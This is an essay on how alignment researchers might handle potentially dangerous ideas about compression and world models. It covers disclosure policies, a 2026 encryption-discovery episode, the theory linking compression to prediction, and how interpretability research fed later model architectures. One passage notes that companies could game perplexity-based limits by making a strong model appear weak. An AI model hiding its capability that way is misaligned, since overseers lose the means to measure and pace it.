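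The rules on honesty are more permissive than the ones Taylor remembered at MIRI. Employees may tell colleagues that they are working on a secret project, but nothing more about it. They shouldn't volunteer that they are keeping secrets from outsiders, but if someone asks directly, they should admit that they follow a policy of withholding certain information and explain why. Outsiders who ask then at least know that an employee may have a reason for staying silent.

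Under Conjecture's policy, anyone who deliberately broke the rules would be fired immediately, including senior managers. The coordinator would decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless the coordinator was the suspect, in which case the next person on the succession list would decide. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that people would report them quickly. Outside the company, it relied mostly on reputation, reasoning that alignment is a small field and people would remember who had leaked something they had agreed to keep secret.

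An independent researcher can easily copy Conjecture's access list and its rule about asking before adding someone. Dismissal is harder to copy, and so is Conjecture's preference for applying the policy to whole projects and code repositories. Conjecture chose these because it found single ideas very hard to keep track of, and a sketch of how to solve truesight and dataset-assembly is a single idea. Conjecture also wanted people to share secrets by word of mouth where possible. This leaves fewer documents to leak but works poorly for mathematics, because a critic needs to see the steps of a proof.

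### Slow decisions and missing criteria

Forum readers generally welcomed the policy but saw several ways it could slow research. One worried that the coordinator could hold everything up, as people with great power over a project tend to do when they aren't in constant contact with it. A team might lose two months waiting for a busy coordinator to approve three useful colleagues. The reader thought the coordinator should be required to answer very quickly whenever a team was waiting. Informal circles have a similar problem, since the people most worth asking are often the busiest.

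Another reader disliked the requirement for unanimity because it makes restrictions harder to lift as more people learn the secret. If each member independently agrees to release a project with probability 90 percent, three members will all agree 73 percent of the time, but ten members only 35 percent. Unanimity does protect against the *unilateralist's curse*, in which any one person can release something, so the least cautious person decides for everyone. But it also lets the most cautious member block a release. The reader preferred that the number of approvals required rise more slowly than the size of the group.

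A third, more basic complaint came from someone who wanted help deciding which ideas to treat as hazardous, and why. They found that the policy was mostly about process. Its only guidance on content is a list of five examples. Three are leaks of code, a technique or a specific theory that makes networks train faster. The other two are attention hazards, in which outsiders learn that Conjecture has used, or is interested in using, a published technique for the same purpose.

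A compression method that doesn't use a neural network would not match any of the five. The coordinator would have to fall back on the general rule about projects that could conceivably advance capabilities, which is so broad that almost any theory of abstraction could start as secret. A trusted circle therefore still has to judge ideas one at a time, and its members may know more than the author but have no better measure.

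It is hard to tell how long the policy lasted. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), an edited version of the same rules on the company's website, is also dated July 2022. It lists successors by job title instead of first name and omits the examples of outside reviewers, but still requires consulting outsiders. One forum reader had asked for a report after six months, while noting that Conjecture might struggle to write one without revealing something. Conjecture does not appear to have published such a report, so outsiders cannot tell how often a coordinator delayed a project, whether anyone leaked, or whether outside reviewers ever approved a release.

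### Software flaws have a vendor and a fix

Software security has a well-established practice of telling a few people first, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the vendor, the company or group that maintains it. The vendor writes a fix, and the two agree on when to announce the flaw. If the vendor does nothing, the finder can publish anyway after a deadline, often 90 days, so the vendor can't use secrecy as an excuse for inaction. After the announcement, users who install the fix are safe from attackers who read about the flaw.

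A compression idea has no equivalent of a software vendor. AI companies are the organisations best able to judge the idea and act on a warning about it, but a report that would lead a software company to remove a flaw would give an AI company a reason to adopt the method. There is also no fix that other people could install to make a stronger predictor harmless. The nearest equivalent would be a solution to alignment, which is what the research is trying to help with.

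The 90-day deadline is meant to hurry a vendor, and here there is no vendor. If a method is dangerous today, waiting 90 days doesn't make it safer to publish. An author can still set a date to reconsider the decision, because by then the method may have failed a test or somebody else may have published it.

### The encryption secret of 2026

A mathematical discovery is a closer parallel to compression, and AI companies had to handle one in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, no vendor can patch them. The companies promptly reported them to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings.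 They did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, privately told the National Security Agency (NSA) and another federal body that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations began in the summer and stayed secret until late in the year.

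That supports Ruthenis's claim that groups can keep secrets, though these groups were large companies and an intelligence agency, and they had to keep the secret only for months. The episode gives less reason to think anyone can control what insiders do with an idea. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. If even a government's request leaves that unclear, an alignment researcher can hardly expect to verify that private readers aren't pursuing an idea.

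Rumours began before any official announcement. On 29 November, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) described a weekend of speculation on social media, including talk of a fast method for factoring large numbers, which could expose data protected by RSA, a widely used form of encryption. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase said it had seen no specific, actionable information about an immediate practical threat. People outside the circle could neither confirm the rumours nor rule them out.

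*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December three US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. VandeHei attributes the timing to the agency's alarm at the companies' progress and to fears that China might steal the work.

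Early news of a weakness in encryption can do some good because defenders can act on it without knowing the method of attack. Replacement standards that use different mathematics already exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to them from several years away to the first half of 2027. But a rumour that a small group had found a far better way to compress text would only encourage competitors, since nobody else would have a vulnerable system to replace.

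### Who could judge a private idea

Cryptographers also set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which offers advice on disclosure and on communication with the people affected. Its 21 listed members come from universities, research institutions and industry, and serve in a personal capacity. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group but stressed that it was independent of the company. Otto noted that the group had not explained on its website how it would choose incidents, how it would publish findings or whether it had any formal authority.

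A similar panel for compression and world models could tell an author things that a few friends might not know, such as whether specialists tried a similar idea in the 1990s. It would also give newcomers someone to consult. But it should show each idea to only two or three suitable members. If each member independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all 21 members of a panel keep it is 34 percent, compared with 86 percent for three. The panel would also have to decide whether employees of AI companies could serve, since they would often be the best qualified and the most able to use what they read.

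Reviewers who work in private can be hard to hold accountable. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased AI models as something like a secret regulatory regime, in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and has not explained the secrecy. Outsiders can't tell whether those decisions were right. A panel on dual-use ideas could avoid some of this problem by publishing how many submissions it received and how many it advised against releasing, without describing them.

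Authors who submit ideas privately may also worry about credit. The forum writer niplav and a co-author sketched a registry that would address this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a text. Changing the text changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to a long description. A researcher would write down a hazardous idea, send only its hash to the registry, and reveal the description later to prove when they had it. The registry would then pay them for not having published. In the suggested formula, the payment is

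d × t / n + p × √d,

where d is the danger of the idea, t is the time since the researcher registered it, n is the number of people who found it, and p is the probability that someone else would have discovered it anyway. With d = 100, t = 4, n = 1 and p = 0.5, the payment is 405 units. If a second person finds the idea, it falls to 205.

The proposal came from a few hours of thought. Its authors called it "Bad IDEA" because they expected it to do more harm than good in biosecurity, though they thought it might help with AI capabilities. One drawback they listed is that it would reward people for looking for dangerous ideas. Dividing by n is meant to discourage sharing, so the registry would also favour complete silence over asking a trusted reader for criticism. Somebody would still have to judge d and p, which are as hard to measure as any other quantity in this debate. But the hash is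 useful even without the payments, because an author can publicly post a hash of a sketch before sending the sketch to anybody, and later prove they had written it by that date.

### Sharing an untested idea

Someone with a rough, untested idea about compression can start by searching the literature, since Beren found that supposedly dangerous ideas were often years old. They can then consider how much the idea could do if it worked. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a summary of forum writing based on research by Corey Wood, calls this its "potency". A trick that might save 1 percent of the bits in a compressed file needs less care than a complete method for learning abstractions. Wood's research also supports using the term "potential information hazard" when an author has no specific reason to expect harm, which might discourage people from exaggerating the importance of their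 ideas.

The author then needs one reader who meets Ruthenis's three conditions, which are that they understand the risk, are discreet, and have something to contribute. It helps if the reader's employer would have no use for the idea. Under Conjecture's rules for private projects, staff discuss the hazard with a new recipient before telling them anything. An independent author can do the same with a first message that asks whether the recipient is willing to keep the method private and whom they would want to consult. If this message describes the problem but not the method, a person who says no learns very little.

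Authors may prefer to ask an AI system. Ruthenis hopes to eventually give a formal version of the agenda to AI systems that are extremely good at mathematics, which could save years of work. But anyone who types an unpublished compression method into a company's chatbot sends it to an organisation that trains language models. Running a model on the author's own computer avoids this, even if that model is less capable.

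A trusted reader can say whether the idea is already known, where it seems to fail, and who could use it if it worked. If it clearly fails, the author can publish the failure. If the reader is unsure, a small private test or a second reader may settle it, and the author should keep a list of everyone who knows. If the idea holds up, the group can agree on a date to review the decision (Conjecture reviewed its decisions quarterly) and on how many members must consent to its release. These terms are easier to agree on before anyone knows how valuable the idea is.

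Many people with an idea don't know anyone suitable to share it with. Ruthenis invited strangers to send sensitive suggestions by private message, but didn't promise to engage with all of them in depth. An author who gets no answer can post the problem without the method and see who replies with something useful.

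## Would a better compression or world-model method make AI more dangerous?

A trusted reader of a private sketch has to judge how much harm it could do. Ruthenis thought it obvious that powerful compression algorithms are dual-use, and most of the debate about disclosure has accepted this. A better compressor is a better predictor, but that doesn't necessarily make an AI system more dangerous. The theory linking compression to prediction dates from the 1960s, and since November 2026 companies that build the most powerful models have also provided measurements.

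### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a way of predicting that no computer program can beat by more than a fixed amount. It combines every predictor that anyone could write as a program. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The probability of some data x is then the weighted sum

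S(x) = Σ 2^(−L(q)) · q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that program q gives to the data. Programs that thought the actual data unlikely lose influence, and short programs that predicted well come to dominate.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* derives a guarantee from this in one step. Every term in the sum is positive, so S(x) is at least as large as the term for any single program q. Taking logarithms gives

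−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + L(q).

The ideal predictor therefore encodes the data in at most the number of bits the best program uses, plus the length of that program. If the best program is 10,000 bits long, this adds at most 0.01 bits per token over a text of a million tokens. This bound is also the total description length that Ruthenis wants to minimize, so the agenda is in effect a search for one very good term in Solomonoff's sum.

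Nobody can compute the whole sum. It covers infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. A computer could get closer to the right answer by running more programs for longer, but its user would never know how close it was. Even searching only short programs by brute force is impractical, since there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits.

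The theory gives good reason to expect that a system with very short descriptions of the world would predict it very well. But we can't tell from it what an AI company would gain from a method that shortens a text file by another 5 percent.

### Language models as compressors

*Language Modeling Is Compression*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, used arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors. It tested them on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, images and recorded speech, split into 2,048-byte chunks because the models could take in only short inputs. Each image chunk was a greyscale patch of 32 by 64 pixels, with one byte per pixel.

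Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed the images to 43.4 percent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 percent. The image format PNG reduced the images to 58.5 percent, and the audio format FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3 percent. Chinchilla was evidently picking up regularities in data very different from text.

The results for four other compressors, as percentages of the original size, are harder to interpret.

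| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |

Gzip and LZMA2 are ordinary file compressors, and here they had the advantage of working on whole files. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. But in the last column the small transformer is the best of the four and Llama 2 is by far the worst, because compressing one gigabyte of text can't save enough space to offset 14 GB of parameters. Llama 2 can answer questions and write simple programs, while the small transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, can do little more than imitate Wikipedia.

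The total Ruthenis wants to minimize includes the model, so it can rank systems very differently than usefulness would. A company may have no interest in a method that achieves a low total on a small body of data. The two rankings converge as the amount of data grows, and the agenda aims to describe far more than a gigabyte.

The paper also mentions *prequential coding*, which causes a problem for the agenda's hopes of readability. This method counts the length of the script that trains the model instead of the parameters, and the decoder repeats the training as it decodes. It takes a lot of compute, but it compresses better with large neural networks and gives a network a short definition in ordinary Python. Someone could read every line of that script and find out nothing about what the trained network has learned. The shortest description of the world might be like that too, unless the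 method also limits the compute needed to unpack it. A company would be happy with excellent compression of this sort, even though it wouldn't help anyone understand the model.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* tested whether language models that compress text better also do better on ordinary tasks, comparing 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, the researchers collected roughly 100 million characters of recent web pages, code or mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

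They measured bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently. A model that needs 3 bits for a token of 4 characters uses 0.75 bits per character. Another that needs 3.5 bits for a token of 5 characters uses more bits per token but only 0.70 per character. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95. Compression statistically accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in the models' scores.

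That is a very close relationship, but all 31 models were neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. A developer with more data and better engineers will probably improve both compression and benchmark scores, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the ability comes from compression itself. The study covered only base models (those not yet trained as assistants) and inputs of up to 1,900 tokens. It provides little evidence about a new kind of compressor, since a program can compress text reasonably well without being able to answer any benchmark questions, as LZMA2 does.

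The linear relationship between bits and benchmark scores describes those benchmarks, and doesn't mean that saving the same number of bits always adds the same amount of ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that AI capability has no natural unit. It compares prediction loss to a person's reaction time, which doesn't rise or fall in step with intelligence.

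### Perplexity in late 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki released measurements of much stronger models. They give log-perplexity, the average code length per token in natural-log units instead of bits. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks perceived real-world performance.

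According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40 percent), and a model at about 0.76 (47 percent) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability for the correct token would be about 50 percent.

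These gains look tiny given how different the models are. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. So someone who finds a method that lowers log-perplexity by 0.05 can't tell from that number what the next model would be able to do.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

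One explanation is that AI systems have started to speed up research on training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) prefers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined two years of human research in a single model, code-named Spud, and had plenty of unused computing power for larger runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain, only that this should be the default until someone offers a better explanation.

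The shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the figures correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the nearly flat part of the curve hides some progress. The test set is also small and comes from OpenAI's own code. Still, under both gw's explanation and the more dramatic one, pretraining improved a great deal in 2026. A new way to make better predictors would arrive when companies know how to profit from them.

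But AI progress has also come from sources other than better prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, above all the reinforcement learning that produced models that reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but overall capability scores of 127 and 149.

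In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov estimated the size of this effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the perplexity of its base model. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that pace didn't depend on better compression, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Results were similar for code, web pages and other text, so it is less worrying that OpenAI tested only on code.

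That leaves roughly half of the progress to better base models, which a compression method would help improve. Ivanov was unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models. The estimate also covers a period when everything was improving at once, so we can't infer from it what would happen if prediction alone suddenly became much better.

### Perplexity as a limit

Pachocki hoped that companies would control the pace of AI development with common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The proposal more or less assumes that better compression makes AI more dangerous, so the objections to it are also relevant to compression research.

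Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He likes it much less as a limit, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and because companies could easily game it. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems.

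Ivanov gives an extreme example of how perplexity can understate a model's capability. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable the model is. Companies might find less contrived ways to make a strong model look weak. Making a weak model look strong is harder, because a low perplexity on text the model has never seen is hard to fake.

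Kaplan also expected that companies might use their time within a limit to look for better ways to train. A company could use a published compression method to reach the permitted perplexity with less computing power and use the savings for reinforcement learning, or it could keep the method until the limit changed. A limit would therefore reduce the harm from a published method but not eliminate it. The limit would also apply to Ruthenis's world model, which is supposed to contain no agent but would have very low perplexity if it worked.

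### From predictor to agent

A predictor becomes an agent when someone adds a goal and a search over predicted outcomes. The program uses the predictor to forecast the outcome of each available action, scores each outcome against the goal, and takes the action with the best score. Then it observes what happened and starts again. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, who later co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, defined AIXI, an ideal agent of this kind that uses Solomonoff's sum as its predictor and, like the sum, cannot be computed.

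For real systems, the search is a serious obstacle. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are about 10 trillion sequences of ten actions, far too many to try. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, gets around this by learning which sequences are worth trying. Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020).

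MuZero has three neural networks. The first turns what the system observes, such as a board position or the latest frames of a video game, into a compact internal state. The second takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. The third uses a state to estimate which actions are promising and how much reward is likely to follow.

To choose a move, MuZero starts from the present state and predicts where a promising sequence of actions would lead. When it reaches a new state, it estimates that state's value and uses the estimate to update the value of every action that led there. It does this 800 times for each move in a board game and 50 times in an Atari game, then favours the action it explored most often. Afterwards it compares its predictions with the real rewards and results, and adjusts all three networks.

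MuZero's search looked ahead without being given the rules of the game. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

MuZero's networks learn to predict only what matters for reward and for choosing actions, not the screen itself, so the goal shapes the model from the start. Language models are a closer parallel to adding an agent to a finished world model, because companies first train a general predictor and then use reinforcement learning to make it pursue tasks. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, at roughly equal loss, gives some idea of how much that later stage can add.

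To turn Ruthenis's world model into an agent, someone would have to express a goal in the model's terms. A readable model would make this easier. If the model has a labelled entry for a company's bank balance, a programmer can write a goal that refers to that entry, which is much harder with the unlabelled numbers inside a neural network. Readability would also help an alignment researcher specify what people actually want, so the dual use here comes from the interpretability as well as the compression.

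The model would also have to predict the results of actions, not just what comes next in a record of the past. For example, people carrying umbrellas can help a model predict rain, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause rain. A very short description of the world would probably contain causes, since they explain many observations at once, but a merely good compressor might rely on coincidences.

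Finally, the model would have to be fast for an agent to use it. If each prediction took an hour, the 800 predictions MuZero makes for one chess move would take over a month. People could still learn physics from a model that slow. Speed is therefore one of the few properties that matter much more to an agent than to a reader, so a result that makes a readable model faster deserves more caution than one that makes it clearer.

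*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proved a connection in the opposite direction. It showed that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices.

Suppose the observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. For the next 100 presses, the agent can choose either the goal that the door opens at most k times or the goal that it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely one. If it switches when k reaches about 30, it is acting as though each press had a 30 percent chance of opening the door. Repeating this for other actions and situations recovers a model of the whole environment. The model becomes more accurate as the agent improves or can handle longer goals. The proof assumes a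 simplified environment that the agent can observe completely, and it doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step.

A world model alone isn't an agent. A perfect model of the weather, for example, has no goal and takes no actions. But anyone building a general agent needs a world model, so an easier way to get one would help. How much it would help depends on what else is missing. Companies already have fairly general agents, which presumably contain world models, and they may now need better rewards or longer memory more than better prediction.

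### Doubts about the agenda

None of this matters much if the agenda can't work, and readers gave Ruthenis several reasons to think it can't.

One objection was that a good world model may need an agent to choose what to learn. A biologist studying a disease decides which experiment to do next, and a fixed collection of records may not contain the answer. A partial reply is that people have already made many such choices and written down the results, which is why language models can learn so much from text. A program can also choose which calculations to try in order to shorten a description, without having any goals in the outside world. These replies are less convincing for knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how to upload a mind. People might have to do new experiments wherever the model's predictions were uncertain. If the objection is right, a predictor without an agent would be weaker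 than Ruthenis hopes, and adding an agent would remove the feature that was supposed to make the plan safe.

Another objection was that the plan requires a revolution in program induction. Finding a 100-bit program by trying every possibility takes about 10³⁰ attempts. If the program divides into ten 10-bit parts that can be found separately, about 10,000 attempts are enough. Learning concepts one at a time is supposed to provide this kind of shortcut, with each concept judged by how many bits it saves. But some concepts may save nothing until several others are in place, and then the search becomes enormous again. Truesight and dataset-assembly depend on each other in much this way.

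This objection implies that success is less likely but would be more dangerous. A general way to find short programs that explain data would be useful for far more than readable world models, and it would advance AI capabilities even if the rest of the agenda failed.

Readers also worried that making models interpretable could set their predictive performance back several generations. Suppose a company's best predictor scores 0.76 on OpenAI's measure and a readable version scores 0.91. The readable version would predict about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023. People might learn a good deal from it, but probably not the unknown physics or neuroscience that the agenda is meant to uncover. Ruthenis expects the opposite, because on the agenda's assumptions the shortest description is also readable. The training script example is a reason to doubt that. If readability does greatly reduce predictive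 performance, work on it will resemble Soares's interval arithmetic and be safer to publish.

The most mathematical objection comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that powerful predictors must be complex. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that runs the predictor to get its guess for the next bit of a sequence, then outputs the opposite bit. The predictor is wrong every time, yet the program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits must therefore be about n bits long itself, or longer. Legg also showed that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, mathematicians can't prove that a given predictor is this powerful, even if it is.

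Legg's theorem leaves open the possibility that a short, elegant algorithm could do what Ruthenis wants. The theorem would rule this out if it applied directly to the agenda, but it concerns predictors that can handle every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences constructed to defeat them. The agenda needs a method that works on the actual world, which is not constructed that way. A short program can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that looks for repetitions will learn to continue a random block of a billion bits that repeats forever, though nobody could describe the block in much less than a billion bits.

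The theorem also doesn't rule out a three-page sketch containing something powerful. The trained predictor has to be complex, but it can get most of its complexity from data. The script that trains a large language model, for example, is tiny compared with the model it produces.

Most of these doubts date from September 2025. AI has since become far better at mathematics, so a subproblem may now take much less time to solve if someone can state it precisely, which nobody had yet done for truesight. That improves the agenda's chances of success, and also those of anyone else who has the sketch.

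### The danger of success and the danger of a sketch

People who disagree about whether an idea is dangerous may be answering different questions. The danger of a working method depends mainly on how general and fast it is. A fast method that predicted text, images and other data much better than neural networks do would almost certainly help companies build stronger agents, so it is reasonable to call it dual-use. A slow method that explained one gigabyte of biology would be much less worrying.

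How much a particular sketch helps bring such a method about is a separate question from how dangerous the method would be. Suppose publishing a new idea about truesight would raise the agenda's chance of success from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. That increase is the same however good or bad success would be. Someone who thinks success would give a careless company a decisive lead may find the increase unacceptable, while someone who thinks it would advance AI by about as much as one more year of ordinary progress probably won't mind.

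Past improvements suggest how much a single idea usually helps. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the best public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Over six years, a factor of 3.7 is a gain of about 24 percent a year from all the published improvements to models and training methods combined. An untested idea from one researcher would normally add a small fraction of that, if anything. Ruthenis's approach differs enough from ordinary pretraining that this average may be a poor guide, but it is a sensible starting point.

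These experiments used training runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, which is very small by the standards of AI companies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many ideas help little at that size but more in larger runs. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of a network for each token) makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han may therefore have underestimated what better models contribute at full size.

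The same problem affects the small private test that an author might run before deciding whether to publish. The author should repeat the test at 100 million and a billion parameters, because a method that looks harmless at 10 million, where it saves only 0.5 percent of the bits, may save more in larger models. If the savings grow to 1 and then 2 percent, the author has reason for caution. A method whose savings shrink from 4 to 2 and then 1 percent is less worrying, even though it looked much better at first. An independent researcher soon runs out of money for these tests, and a cautious author would be especially reluctant to ask the companies that could afford the larger ones.

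## Has published alignment research made AI more capable?

Chan thought alignment work had accidentally produced very few capability insights, if any, while Leake thought hardly any research helps only with alignment. Both claims are partly about the past, so others can check them. The two most common examples are a discovery about how language models copy patterns and a method for training models on people's preferences.

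### From induction heads to H3

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) wanted to reverse-engineer language models so that developers could address safety problems more systematically. Their paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describes a circuit made of two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. The first attention head has marked "Potter" with the information that "Harry" came just before it. When the model reaches the new "Harry", the second head, called the *induction head*, attends to the token with that mark and makes "Potter" more likely as the next word. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training.

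Olsson and colleagues proposed that circuits called induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They analysed 34 transformers and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. They found strong evidence of causation in small models made only of attention layers, but mostly correlational evidence in large models.

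Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this work to design a substitute for attention called H3. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation for a text of n tokens grows as n². A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. In training, a fast Fourier transform can process the whole text in time that grows as n log n. Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies n² by a million, but n log n by only about 2,000.

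Earlier state space models already had this scaling, but they predicted text badly. Fu and colleagues used two small tests to find out why. In the induction test, which they took from the Anthropic work, a model receives 30 tokens. A special marker appears somewhere in the sequence and again at the end, and the model must produce whatever followed it the first time. In the other test, associative recall, the model must produce the value that goes with one of several keys. They credited this test to a 2016 machine learning paper.

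H3 combines two state space components. One stores the last few tokens, so it can detect when a value has just followed a key. The other can store the value for the rest of the text. The layer can compare tokens by multiplying the components' outputs by other signals from the input. The table shows percent accuracy on the tests, and perplexity on web text for models of about 125 million parameters.

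| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

H3 performed nearly as well as the transformer. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction test, did almost as well as H3 once each had two attention layers, so at this size the ordinary attention layers helped more than the new design did.

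*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalized H3 by replacing its state space components with filters that span the whole text, and alternating these with multiplications as many times as the designer chose. It too relied on tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less computation, and at 64,000 tokens it ran 100 times as fast as optimized attention.

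In a wider comparison, *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and found that designs like H3 and Hyena still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. On average, 82 percent of the gap came from the 6.4 percent of tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the same text. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size. The designers had improved their models on earlier tests that were too easy to reveal this weakness, because they used one question, at a fixed position, with a tiny vocabulary.

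### What became of these designs

In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of H3, one commenter knew of no real capability advance that had come from interpretability, and especially none that still worked in larger models. The commenter expected most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks to do worse than simpler methods with more computing power. That was a fair assessment of H3 and Hyena, but their successors did much better.

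Gu and Dao (2023) wrote in *Mamba* that they drew intuition from two tasks, one of which was the induction test. Earlier state space models applied the same fixed rule to every token. Mamba lets each token influence what the model stores and forgets, so it can skip filler and keep a name. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, it solved the induction test perfectly at a million tokens, while no other method worked beyond twice the training length. Gu and Dao also showed that the gates of older recurrent networks are a special case of their mechanism.

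Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, then combined the forgetting in Mamba's second version with a learning rule from 1960. Their model stores associations between keys and values in a matrix S, which it updates at each token by

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ,

where k is the new key, v is its value, α is the share of the old memory to keep, and β is how strongly to overwrite. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the new value completely replaces whatever the model had stored under that key. For example, if a story moves a ring from a drawer to a pocket, the model can update the ring's location without forgetting everything else. When it had to find a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens, this design succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Mamba-2. At 8,000 tokens it managed only 30 percent, which helps to explain why developers usually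 keep some attention layers.

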